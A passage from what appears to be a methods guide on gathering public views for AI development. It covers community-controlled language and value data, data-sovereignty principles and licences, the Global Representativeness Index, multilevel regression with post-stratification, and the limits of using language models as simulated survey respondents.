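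Before relying on a model's translation, the organiser can test it on respondents. A random half of the respondents in one country get the model's version and the other half get the version from the full procedure. Because the split is random, a consistent difference in their answers must come from the wording. The comparison can't show which version is closer to the original, so people who speak both languages still need to examine any question on which the halves differ. If the halves answer alike, the organiser can use the model more freely in that language, but not in others, where it may translate less well.

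## Language and value data collected by communities themselves

In the methods described so far, an outside organiser writes the questions, picks the people and keeps the answers. A community can instead decide what to collect, who takes part and on what terms outsiders may use the results. Such projects are based on data sovereignty, a community's authority over how data about it is collected, stored and used. Many start with language, because people can't tell a chatbot what they want in a language it can't process.

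### Te Hiku Media's speech data

Te Hiku Media is a charity in the far north of New Zealand that belongs to five iwi, or Māori tribes. It broadcasts in Māori, which only about 4% of New Zealanders speak, so the 5% rule for choosing survey languages would leave Māori out. According to Te Hiku Media's *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (2022), elders and other native speakers passed two resolutions in May 2013 that started the station's move into digital technology. Staff later found that transcribing thousands of hours of archive recordings by hand took too long. In 2018 they won funding to teach computers Māori.

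Te Hiku Media, a Māori tribal radio station, first explained the project's purpose to elders and asked them to read phrases aloud at the station. It then opened the project to learners, children and everyone else. NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* reports that more than 2,500 people signed up and read over 200,000 phrases in ten days. This produced about 300 hours of speech, or roughly seven minutes per person. Te Hiku Media credits its success partly to the trust it had built in the community since 1990, which a company new to the community would not have had.

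The station calls itself the guardian of the recordings, not their owner. It doesn't release them openly, and it judges each request for access by Māori custom.

Te Taka Keegan, a computer scientist at the University of Waikato, has held back a synthetic Māori voice while he discusses its future with the speaker's three iwi (tribes), according to Telkom University's *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026). He wants to pass guardianship of the voice to the iwi. A company in Wellington has donated a year of hosting and computing power, so the iwi will eventually need another way to pay for both.

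### OCAP and CARE

Two sets of principles describe what such control involves. First Nations in Canada developed OCAP in 1998, while running a health survey of their own. The letters stand for:

- Ownership: the community owns its information collectively, as a person owns personal information.
- Control: it decides on every stage, from the questions to the publication.
- Access: its members can see data about them, whoever holds the data.
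- Possession: it physically holds the data, so it doesn't have to rely on an outsider's promises.

The Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) in 2019. The alliance wrote them to complement the FAIR principles, under which scientists should make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. Data can meet all four FAIR principles without benefiting the people who supplied it.

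Suppose a developer wants 500 speakers of a small language to rank chatbot replies. Neither OCAP nor CARE is law, but if the developer followed OCAP, a body chosen by the community would approve the prompts, see the results before publication and keep the original answers on its own computers. Under CARE, the developer would also have to say what the speakers gain, such as a chatbot that works in their language. OCAP is easier to check because anyone can find out who holds the files, while people may disagree about whether a benefit is collective.

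### Larger projects with less community control

Masakhane, founded in 2019, is a network of African language researchers run by people who speak many of the languages they study. Nearly 50 of them wrote its 2020 paper on machine translation, which covered more than 30 languages. Some had no formal training in the field. They chose which problems to work on, but other speakers of these languages had not elected them as representatives.

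Cohere, a Canadian AI company, designed the Aya project and recruited volunteers for it. About 3,000 people in 119 countries wrote or corrected some 204,000 prompts and answers in 65 languages, which Cohere released in 2024 for anyone to use. In some languages, a few people supplied most of the material, so a model trained on it may reproduce their habits.

Mozilla's Common Voice, which started in 2017, lets anyone record themselves reading sentences or check other people's recordings, and now covers more than 130 languages. Mozilla puts the recordings in the public domain, so a company can build a product from them without owing the speakers anything. In 2025 it moved the downloads to a new platform, Mozilla Data Collective, where communities can offer their own datasets under terms they choose. Common Voice remains free for all uses.

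Karya, an Indian organisation, pays people for data work they can do on a phone. Karya's *End of The Year 2025* (2025) reports 134,565 registered workers, 58% of them women, and $3.2 million in wages so far. That averages $24 per worker, although three workers profiled in the report had earned between $333 and $1,500. Karya has also drawn up a code of conduct on pay, consent and complaints. But fair pay doesn't give workers a say in what the data are for, and the client presumably decides that on most projects.

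### Communities that write the test

Some projects collect judgements as well as language. In Karya's Sanmati project, 20,000 low-income women in eight Indian states helped define what counts as gender bias in six languages. The project produced more than 15,000 sentences, which Karya plans to turn into a test for bias in Indian-language datasets.

Karya, Microsoft Research India and the Collective Intelligence Project also run Samiksha, in which community members write questions for chatbots and rate the replies. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot on health. The team first asked five health organisations what people want to know and what a good reply looks like. Fifteen paid native speakers of Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam then wrote 810 questions. Some would be unlikely to appear in a test translated from English, such as whether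 papaya leaves help against dengue, or what to do when older women at home say to breastfeed a newborn immediately but the hospital's doctors prevent it.

The organisations also suggested judging replies on whether they ask for missing details, reassure people without prescribing, and take the family into account. Raters in the pilot found it hard to judge whether a medical answer was accurate. In the full version, researchers instead asked raters whether they would trust the answer and whether it showed an understanding of their local context.

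*Samiksha*, by Bhat, Hamna and colleagues, reports on that full version, which involved 14 organisations, 11 languages and 23,785 questions about health, law, finance and education. Native speakers made about 150,000 ratings. When they compared two replies, they rejected both 24% of the time and called both good only 0.6% of the time. A simple ranking would have hidden those rejections. Some replies to questions in Bengali recommended payment apps used in Bangladesh, which were no help to people in India.

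The results for GPT-5 depended on who judged it and how:

| Judges and method | GPT-5's rank |
|---|---|
| AI models, scoring replies one at a time | 1st of 17 |
| People, scoring replies one at a time | 14th of 14 |
| People, choosing between two replies | 2nd of 14 |

The two human rankings may differ because GPT-5's long, jargon-heavy replies gave raters more faults to mark but were still often better than the alternative. The gap between first and last place was also only 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 3. A developer who reports that "Indian communities" rated a model last should therefore say which task the raters were doing.

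Some model developers already use community-written questions. *UPDESH* (2025), a project on training data for Indian languages, used 4,399 questions gathered by the same method to compare versions of its models. At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, AI companies made voluntary commitments on multilingual evaluation. CCG Delhi's *A multilingual paradigm for AI created by all for all* warns that these commitments could become a box-checking exercise without more people and money.

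### What the licences require

A community that shares its data needs terms that outsiders have to follow. Ordinary open licences give a student in Namibia and a company with its own data centres the same rights, but only the company can do much with them. Researchers in Namibia collected more than 5,000 sentences in Oshindonga with English translations, then couldn't release them because no licence would have ensured that the people who created the data benefited.

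African researchers and lawyers wrote the Nwulite Obodo Open Data License to address inequity in open licences for African data. Its conditions depend on where users are and how developed that place is, as *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets* (Okorie and Omino, 2025) explains. CIPIT's *NOODL* cites a first use in 2025, for datasets in Dholuo at Maseno University in Kenya. *The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework that uses fees from foreign companies to pay for more recordings.

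| Licence | Who may use the data or tools | What users owe | How the terms bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaitiakitanga (Te Hiku Media) | Those whose purpose fits Māori custom, decided case by case | Respect for the source, and a return of any benefit to it | A signed agreement before access to the software tools |
| Nwulite Obodo | Anyone, on terms that vary with the user's location and circumstances | A share of the benefits, depending on the user | A standard public licence attached to the dataset |
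| Esethu | Researchers and other non-commercial users; companies by agreement | Credit and sharing under the same terms; a fee from non-African companies | A public licence, plus a separate commercial contract |

The Kaitiakitanga terms are the strictest. For Te Hiku's speech tools, they ban surveillance, tracking, mining Māori data and building new collections of Māori text or speech, according to *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* (Kukutai, 2024). Under Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License*, users who submit recordings for transcription remain the guardians of those recordings. Te Hiku also accepts limits on its own use of other people's material. Its agreement with the public broadcaster over archive recordings rules out financial gain and any reuse beyond what the two have agreed (RNZ, 2024).

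Contracts bind only the people who sign them, and OpenAI didn't need Te Hiku's signature to train its Whisper speech model on audio from the web. That audio included nearly 1,400 hours labelled as Māori, more than four times what Te Hiku's campaign collected. Kukutai points out that New Zealand has no Māori data sovereignty law and that its Privacy Act doesn't recognise collective privacy. RNZ's *Iwi leaders unveil AI safeguards to protect Māori data* (2025) reports on a framework for Māori data in AI, which tribal leaders are urging government agencies to adopt. For now, keeping possession of the files is the strongest protection, but it doesn't cover anything already online.

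Esethu's weak point is its definition of an African company. A company qualifies for free use if it is registered and headquartered in an African country, or if its largest shareholding is African. The first test doesn't depend on ownership, so a foreign firm's subsidiary in Nairobi could apparently avoid the fee.

The income from fees may also be small. Rajab and colleagues project that reinvested fees could expand their first dataset from 10 hours to 893 within a year. They assume monthly fees that start at 1% of the original cost and grow by 20% a quarter. But over a year, those fees would total about 16% of the original cost, which would pay for fewer than two more hours at the same cost per hour.

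### Who may speak for a community?

Te Hiku's elders gave the station its mandate at a meeting in the Far North, but 84% of the five tribes' members live elsewhere. A person also belongs to several communities at once: a family, a hapū (subtribe), an iwi and the Māori people as a whole. Researchers in the Tikanga in Technology programme examined whether a general Māori privacy framework is useful to a single hapū, Ngāti Tiipa, one of 33 iwi and hapū in the Waikato confederation. If two of the three iwi want to release Keegan's voice model and the third refuses, they need a rule for deciding, preferably one that all three accepted beforehand.

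Organisations that work with a community have less authority than its own institutions. Samiksha's partners chose their own representatives for the interviews and told the researchers that their own observations could not replace asking users. The partners also disagreed with one another. One health organisation valued a reassuring reply, even if it was slightly optimistic, while another wanted complete facts with references.

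The hardest problem with community control of data is how to treat dissenters. Suppose a council of elders approves a project on family advice but bars questions about leaving a marriage. A young woman who wants a chatbot to answer such questions then has no way to say so. The usual argument for collective control is that one person's data can reveal something about the rest of the community. Someone who uploads a family tree, for example, also discloses their cousins' ancestry. That argument is strong for genealogies and sacred stories but much weaker for opinions about a chatbot's reply, which reveal little about anyone except the person who holds them.

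An organiser should get each person's consent even when the community has given its approval. Before signing an agreement with the community's leaders, the organiser can ask for separate sessions with women and younger people, a private way to respond, and a promise to publish minority views. If the leaders refuse all three, the organiser can still accept their data but should present the results as the leaders' position.

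The contributors aren't a random sample either. All 15 people who wrote questions for the Samiksha pilot were between 19 and 36 and used chatbots regularly, and all but one had studied beyond high school. Eight people recorded Esethu's first dataset, in isiXhosa, and none was over 40. *PARIKSHA*, an earlier evaluation of Indian-language models with 90,000 human judgements, says its workers "represent the average Indian". Hiring people from many places doesn't justify that description, any more than it would for an online panel.

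### Openness, privacy and refusal

Restricted data are harder for outsiders to check. Te Hiku's speech recogniser is 92% accurate for Māori, but other researchers can't test that figure on the original recordings without permission. Restrictions may also make the chatbots most people use worse in a language, since developers have less data to train them on.

Te Hiku Media replies that open release mainly helps those who already have money and computers. The station argues that through open release "we further allow ourselves to be colonised digitally". The Māori technologist Amber Craig made a similar case at the Indigenous Tech Summit in November 2026 (Hill, 2026, *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge*). Craig fears that when the data leaves the community, its value will leave too. A partial compromise is to publish the questions, method and summary results,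 and let outside researchers run their tests on the community's own computers.

In small communities, a few personal details may also be enough to identify a contributor. Suppose 600 adults speak a language, and a dataset records each contributor's gender, one of four age groups and one of three levels of education. That makes 24 combinations, with an average of 25 adults in each. If the dataset also names one of ten villages, there are 240 combinations and an average of 2.5 adults in each, so neighbours could work out who said what. If the dataset includes voice recordings, neighbours may recognise the speaker without any of these details. The organiser can drop the village, merge age groups or keep the individual answers private.

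A community may also refuse to take part. Survey researchers normally record a refusal as missing data, but it can also be an answer. A tribe that doesn't want any chatbot to tell its creation stories has expressed a preference about how AI should behave, and a developer can follow it. Statistical needs rarely justify pressing a community to share more. For example, leaving out a community that makes up 2% of a country's adults can't change a national percentage by more than 2 points.

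An organiser who accepts such limits may reach people whom other methods miss. New Zealand's 2018 census failed to count nearly a third of Māori, according to Kukutai, yet thousands of people volunteered for Te Hiku's campaign within days. Community organisations can also explain answers in ways a questionnaire can't. Education specialists in the Samiksha project noticed that models kept recommending digital careers. A specialist from Nagaland, in north-eastern India, explained that young people there generally hope to move to a bigger city and study beauty and spa work.

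### Combining community data with a survey

Community data are most useful for deciding what a survey should ask. Health specialists who took part in Samiksha warned that a chatbot should never suggest yoga or home remedies alongside advice to see a doctor urgently, because frightened people may choose the remedy and delay treatment. Based on this warning, a survey organiser could show a random sample of people two replies, one with home remedies and one without. If 60% preferred the reply with remedies, the developer would know from the specialists that the other reply is safer, and from the survey that it is less popular and needs a better explanation.

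The organiser shouldn't pool the two sets of answers. Suppose 50% of 80 randomly selected people and 70% of 400 volunteers from community projects prefer a cautious reply. Pooling them gives 67% and appears to cut the margin of error from 11 points to about 4.5. But most of the pooled answers come from volunteers, so the 67% may describe only them, despite the smaller margin. As with online panels, weighting may not fix this.

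How often a topic appears doesn't show how concerned the public is about it either. Samiksha has about 540 questions for each subject in each language by design, so Assamese has as many as Hindi, which has far more speakers. The examples given to writers also influenced what they wrote. In the pilot, a sample question about snakebites led to several about rat bites.

A single contribution can still be enough to act on. If one Bengali speaker in Kolkata shows that a chatbot recommends an app that doesn't work in India, the developer can fix this without knowing how many others have had the same problem. The organiser can publish such findings in a separate part of the report and describe who contributed, who approved the terms and which questions the community declined.

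A community that wants percentages can run its own survey. The Canadian health survey that gave rise to OCAP became the First Nations Regional Health Survey, which selects people at random from community membership lists. A single round has covered more than 20,000 people in over 200 communities. First Nations control the questions and the data, and random selection lets them estimate how common an illness or opinion is among their own people. An AI developer could ask to add a few questions to such a survey, but would have to accept a refusal.

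## Checking how well a finished sample matches the world

Surveys rarely end with exactly the planned sample. An organiser who wanted 80 interviews in Nigeria may have completed only 30, nearly all of them in Lagos. Before publishing results, the organiser should compare the participants with the target population, correct for gaps statistically where possible, and disclose any that remain.

### A score for the match

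The Global Representativeness Index (GRI) expresses this comparison as one number. The organiser divides the population into cells, which can be whole countries or finer groups such as Kenyan women in their thirties. If p is a cell's share of the sample and q is its share of the population, then

GRI = 1 − ½ × (sum of |p − q| over all cells)

The formula halves the sum because an interview in the wrong cell creates two differences, a surplus in that cell and a shortage in another. A score of 1 means the shares match exactly.

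In the earlier example, the four countries had 0.7, 0.175, 0.1 and 0.025 of the population. Equal allocation gives each of them 0.25 of the interviews, so the shares differ by 0.45, 0.075, 0.15 and 0.225. These differences add up to 0.9, and the GRI is 0.55. To match the population, the organiser would have to move 45% of the interviews to another country. The square-root rule gives a GRI of 0.78.

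Adding up the smaller of p and q in each cell gives the same score. A sample therefore can't score higher than the share of the population that lives in the cells it covers. A survey that leaves out China and India, which have 35% of the world's people, can score at most 0.65, however many people it includes from elsewhere.

Dividing the population into finer cells lowers the score even when the sample is allocated as well as possible. Crossing country, gender and age gives 2,699 cells, and a proportional sample of 1,000 would put less than one person in many of them. In simulations by Hadfield, the best possible allocation of 1,000 interviews averaged 0.79 on these cells, and the best allocation of 100 averaged 0.43. Hadfield calls scores above 0.8 "excellent", which is practically out of reach for a sample of 1,000 on this measure, so comparing a score with the best achievable at that sample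 size is more useful than relying on the label.

### The audit of Global Dialogues

In February 2026, Hadfield published scores for the first seven rounds of Global Dialogues and for seven waves of the World Values Survey. The table shows averages.

| | Global Dialogues | World Values Survey |
|---|---|---|
| People per round | 1,075 | 57,600 |
| Countries per round | About 59 | About 40 |
| GRI, country by gender by age | 0.34 | 0.20 |
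| GRI, country by religion | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| GRI, country by urban or rural | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Design effect, country by gender by age | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Effective sample size, country by gender by age | 189 | 5,695 |

Global Dialogues scores well on broad categories (0.99 on gender and 0.83 on continent). It averages 0.60 on country alone and 0.34 on country by gender by age, which is 43% of the ceiling. The seventh round scored no better than the first. Anything below 0.4 is "poor" on Hadfield's scale, although the Collective Intelligence Project calls the Global Dialogues sample representative.

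Hadfield works for the Collective Intelligence Project, which runs Global Dialogues. That makes the low scores more believable, since an employee has little reason to make the survey look worse than it is. The comparison with the World Values Survey calls for more caution, because surveys score higher on the index when they cover many countries, which is what Global Dialogues does best.

The effective sample size falls from 1,075 to 189 in two steps. Dividing by the design effect gives about 354, and the rest of the drop comes from an adjustment that leaves out respondents who don't fit any cell in the population table. By Hadfield's formula, the averages imply that nearly half of the Global Dialogues respondents didn't fit, and nearly three-quarters of those in the World Values Survey. Hadfield doesn't explain why. Perhaps the surveys' age groups or country names differ from those in the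 United Nations table.

Unmatched respondents also lower the GRI, because their share of the sample matches no group in the population data. Part of the gap between 0.34 and the ceiling may therefore come from mismatched labels rather than recruitment. Anyone using the index should first count the unmatched respondents.

When Global Dialogues is weighted to match the world's population by urban and rural residence within each country, the design effect is about 11 and the effective sample size is 96. Online panels have few rural members, so each one gets a very large weight.

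### Why the two measures disagree

The GRI depends only on shares, so interviewing ten times as many people in the same proportions leaves it unchanged but makes the effective sample size ten times as large. The World Values Survey has a lower GRI than Global Dialogues but a far larger effective sample size, because it has more than 50 times as many respondents per round.

Missing cells also affect the two measures differently. Suppose a survey interviews 50,000 people in countries with 20% of the world's population and matches those countries perfectly. Its GRI is 0.2, because 80% of the world is missing. Its design effect is 1 and its effective size is 50,000, because nobody can calculate a weight for countries with no respondents. That effective size, like the World Values Survey's 5,695, describes precision only within the countries the survey covered.

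Missing countries are the bigger problem for a developer who wants a rough worldwide figure, while comparing the covered countries requires the larger effective sample size. Hadfield recommends publishing both numbers.

The score also depends on the population a survey claims to cover. Afrobarometer's ninth round scored 0.53 on country by gender by age against the African countries it covers, with an effective size of 16,152. Africa has about 19% of the world's people, so the same interviews couldn't score above 0.19 against the whole world. That limit isn't a flaw in Afrobarometer, because the survey doesn't claim to describe the world.

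### What a good score can hide

The GRI measures how many people a sample has in each cell, not whether those people are typical of it. The commercial panel in Uganda described earlier would score 0.96 on gender, because 52% of its members were women, compared with 48% in Afrobarometer. It would score 0.70 on education, because 33% had a degree, compared with 3% in Afrobarometer. None of Hadfield's three main measures includes education, internet access or use of AI, so a sample made up entirely of daily chatbot users could get a perfect score on all three.

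The score also depends on the accuracy of the population figures behind it, and its religion data date from 2010. Pew Research Center, which compiled those data, has since released newer figures in Hackett, Stonawski and colleagues' *Dataset of Global Religious Composition Estimates for 2010 and 2020* (2025). According to Pew Research Center (2025), the estimates cover 201 countries and territories with 99.98% of the world's population. Catholic News Agency (2025) reports that the pandemic delayed census data in at least 65 countries, so some of the 2020 figures arrived late.

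The urban and rural figures are a harder problem because countries define towns differently. The index uses the 2018 edition of the UN's urbanization figures. The edition that replaced it, UN DESA's *World Urbanization Prospects 2025* (2025), reports that 58% of the world's people are urban by countries' own definitions, but 81% live in cities or towns by a common definition based on population density. Many places that meet the common definition of a town count as rural in the regions that include India and Nigeria.

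When compared on urban or rural residence alone, a sample that is 80% urban scores 0.78 against the first figure and 0.99 against the second. The organiser should therefore choose a definition of urban before recruiting and word the survey question to fit it, since respondents have their own ideas about whether they live in a town.

The figures under both definitions are based on incomplete counts. The national figures used data from 2019 or later for 155 countries, which have only 65% of the world's people, according to UN DESA's *World Urbanization Prospects 2025 Frequently Asked Questions* (2025). The density-based figures rely on population maps, and a 2025 paper by Láng-Ritter and colleagues argued that such maps miss many rural people. The UN rejects this, pointing out that the researchers tested the maps on land that dams later flooded, where the maps place nobody by design.

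Finally, the index counts every person in the world equally, which may be the wrong standard for a particular survey. In the five-country example from the section on target populations, a sample divided by Claude use would score 0.50 against the general population, even though it would be perfect for a survey of Claude's users. Hadfield's software accepts other population tables, so the organiser can score the sample against the target population it chose.

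### Estimating cells with few people

Suppose a country's sample has 96 adults under 50 and only 4 aged 50 or over, although the older group makes up 20% of the country's adults. The more cautious of two chatbot answers is preferred by 40% of the younger group and 3 of the 4 older people. Ordinary weighting counts each group by its share of the adult population, so the national figure is 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 75%, or 47%. If one of those 3 older people had preferred the other answer, it would have been 42%.

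Multilevel regression with post-stratification (MRP) makes the result less dependent on those four people. It has two steps:

1. A statistical model estimates the answer in every cell. It combines the cell's own answers with a prediction based on related cells, such as younger people in the same country and older people in other countries.
2. The organiser averages the cell estimates, weighting each by the number of people in that cell of the population.

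The first step works roughly like this:

cell estimate = (n × cell's own result + k × prediction) ÷ (n + k)

Here n is the number of respondents in the cell. The model estimates k from the data, and k is large when cells tend to follow the prediction closely. If the prediction for older people is 50% and k is 12, the estimate based on the four older respondents is (4 × 75% + 12 × 50%) ÷ 16, or about 56%. The national figure is then about 43%, and one changed answer would move it by about 1 point instead of 5. With 400 older respondents, the estimate would be 74%, because their answers would carry almost all the weight.

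If the cell is empty, n is 0 and the estimate is the model's prediction. The survey then can't show whether older people in this country differ from that prediction.

In *Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates*, Kim (2026) drew repeated samples of 50 to 800 people from a large South Korean survey and estimated how many men and women in seven age groups used services such as YouTube and messaging apps. With 100 respondents, the partial pooling model was about as accurate as plain averages from 384.

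Kim then removed all respondents from one group at a time and had the model predict that group's answers. The average error was 11.1 points with 50 respondents and 4.6 points with 800, compared with 8.8 and 3.0 when no group was missing. That is a good result, but South Korea is a favourable case. If men in their forties are missing, the model can use the answers of men in their thirties and fifties. If a worldwide survey has nobody from Ethiopia, the model has to predict Ethiopian answers from those of other countries, which may resemble Ethiopia on some questions and not on others.

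The model's 95% intervals also understated the uncertainty. They contained the true figure 86% of the time with 50 respondents and 82% with 800. More data narrowed the intervals but did not correct the errors in the model's assumptions.

MRP also needs a detailed population table. To use gender, age, education and residence together, the organiser has to know, for example, how many rural women over 50 without schooling live in each country, and published censuses often don't include such counts. The separate totals aren't enough to work them out. If 40% of adults are rural and 30% finished secondary school, between 0% and 30% of adults could fall into both groups. Organisers can estimate the missing counts from another survey, but this generally makes the results less precise, according to *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026).

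Marbach's *Bounding MrP* (2026) takes a more cautious approach by calculating the lowest and highest results that fit the published totals. In two well-known political science examples, the resulting range was narrow enough to be useful and often more accurate than MRP with fewer characteristics.

Like weighting, MRP can't correct for respondents who are untypical of the people in their cell. If all four older respondents use chatbots daily, the model treats them as typical older people.

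### Can a language model stand in for missing people?

A language model can supply an answer for any cell, including one with no real respondents. The organiser describes a person, such as a 55-year-old farmer in Niger, and asks the model to answer as that person would. Researchers call the results simulated or synthetic respondents. They cost very little, so they are most tempting in countries where real interviews are hardest to get.

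Simulated survey answers are unreliable when used alone, even for well-studied questions. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) compared simulated answers with two panel surveys on nutrition, politics and economics, and found biases of 24% to 86%.

Simulations also tend to be least accurate in the places where an organiser most needs them. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (Jian, Mou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models on World Values Survey questions in 59 countries and found that they were generally more accurate for richer countries and those with more internet users. More than 95% of Iraqis say they trust their family completely, compared with about 60% of Americans, but one of the better models predicted about 40% for both.

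The language of the prompt could reverse a model's prediction. When people in Jordan had to choose between freedom and security, 90% chose security. A model prompted in English predicted that all of them would choose freedom, but the same model prompted in Arabic predicted that 79% would choose security. Without real Jordanian answers, an organiser could not have known which prediction to believe.

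When language models simulate survey respondents, their accuracy seems to come mostly from being given the country's name. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) compared two small open models with European Social Survey answers from 30 countries. When the better model was given only a respondent's gender and age, its ranking of countries was unrelated to the real one. Adding the country's name raised the typical correlation to 0.52, and further details such as education and politics brought no consistent improvement. Within a country, the model barely predicted how one person's opinion differed from another's.

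Wang also tried averaging the survey results of a country's neighbours, which needs no AI. This average was typically off by 5.6% of the answer scale, compared with 18% for the model. An organiser with no interviews in a country should at least check whether a simulation is more accurate than this average.

Models also make populations look more united than they are. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, tested this on six questions in 12 countries. The most accurate model, which Ziaei had trained on other World Values Survey questions, reproduced half the real spread of opinion, measured by the standard deviation. It reproduced 70% to 87% of the spread for the Western and rich countries in the test but 11% for Nigeria, so a developer who relied on it would conclude that Nigerians nearly all agree.

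The commercial models that Ziaei tested without extra training kept more of the spread, but they were less accurate. GPT-5.4-mini was right 51.0% of the time and Claude Opus 4 was right 48.2%, both less than the 52.6% they would have scored by always guessing the most common answer to each question.

Newer models improve when researchers ask them to predict what someone from a country would say, instead of asking them to play that person. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, naming the country in this way cut the distance between GPT-5.4's answers and people's from 0.34 to 0.27, but for Claude Sonnet 4.6 only from 0.31 to 0.29. Some of the remaining distance was unavoidable, because the test compared a single answer with the whole range of people's answers. But questions about democracy and trust in institutions remained difficult, and a developer might ask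 similar questions about who should control AI.

Real local data help models predict people's answers. Jian and colleagues improved most models' predictions by giving them the same group's answers to related questions. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) reports gains from basing the described people on actual survey answers, particularly for countries that models represent poorly. Both methods work only if someone has already interviewed people in the country.

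### Using predictions without counting them as people

Simulated answers can make a real survey more precise if the survey corrects them. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, use this formula:

estimate = average prediction for the population + average of (real answer − prediction) among respondents

Suppose a model predicts that 70% of a country's adults prefer the cautious reply. For the 500 people in the survey, it predicted 72%, but only 58% chose that reply. The model was 14 points too high, so the corrected estimate is 56%. Even a badly biased model does no harm here if the respondents represent the same population as the predictions. If all 500 came from an unusual panel, the corrected estimate would reproduce the panel's bias.

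In two large American surveys, the best language models have so far increased the effective sample size by only about 3%, compared with 7% to 12% for conventional statistical models trained on earlier answers. Language models may still be worth trying for new questions about chatbots, because there are no earlier answers on which to train a conventional model.

Kim's South Korean experiment suggests a better way to handle thin and empty cells. Kim used simulated answers as a starting estimate for each cell, then updated it with real answers. Empty cells had no real answers, so their error stayed at about 14.4 points no matter how many people Kim surveyed in other cells. Using the average of all respondents did better.

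Kim then added the simulated answers to the MRP model as another predictor, alongside age and sex. The model used the real answers in other cells to set how much weight the simulated answers got. With 50 respondents, the error in empty cells fell from 11.1 to 8.3 points for the better of two sets of simulated answers. With 800 respondents, the improvement was less than a point. Kim added this test after seeing the main results, and it covers only one country, which language models probably contain a lot of information about, so the gain may not be the same in Niger.

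A set of simulated people also has the same gaps as the population it came from. Kim's set contained nobody under 19, so its "teenagers" were all 19 and resembled real 19-year-olds much more than teenagers in general.

Many of these tests used small or older models, and stronger ones may predict better. An organiser can check a model by hiding one country's real answers from it, having it predict them and comparing its predictions with the real answers. Even accurate predictions are estimates, and the organiser should never count them as people consulted.

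### What a report on a "global" sample should disclose

For each country, the report should give the details that a reader should request from a panel supplier (listed in the section on online panels), including the sample's make-up before weighting. A report on a worldwide sample should also disclose:

- **Target population:** whom the results describe, and what share of the world's people that is.
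- **Countries:** the number of interviews in each, and the largest countries left out, with their populations.
- **Fieldwork:** the dates, the survey method and, where one exists, the response rate in each country.
- **Languages:** how many people used each version, and who or what translated it.
- **Internet and AI use:** the shares of participants who are online and who use AI, beside population figures for each country.
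- **Population figures:** their source, year and definitions, especially of "urban".
- **Match:** the GRI for each set of cells, the highest score possible at that sample size, and the share of respondents that the calculation couldn't place.
- **Precision:** the design effect and effective sample size for the worldwide result, including any effect of interviewing in clusters.
- **Weighting principle:** whether people or countries count equally, and whether the organiser decided this before seeing the answers.
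- **Modelled results:** every cell with no respondents whose result comes from a model, and the assumptions behind it.
- **Simulated answers:** the model, its version, the prompts, the test against real answers, and the results without them.
- **Control:** who paid for the survey, who wrote the questions, and who removed respondents and why.
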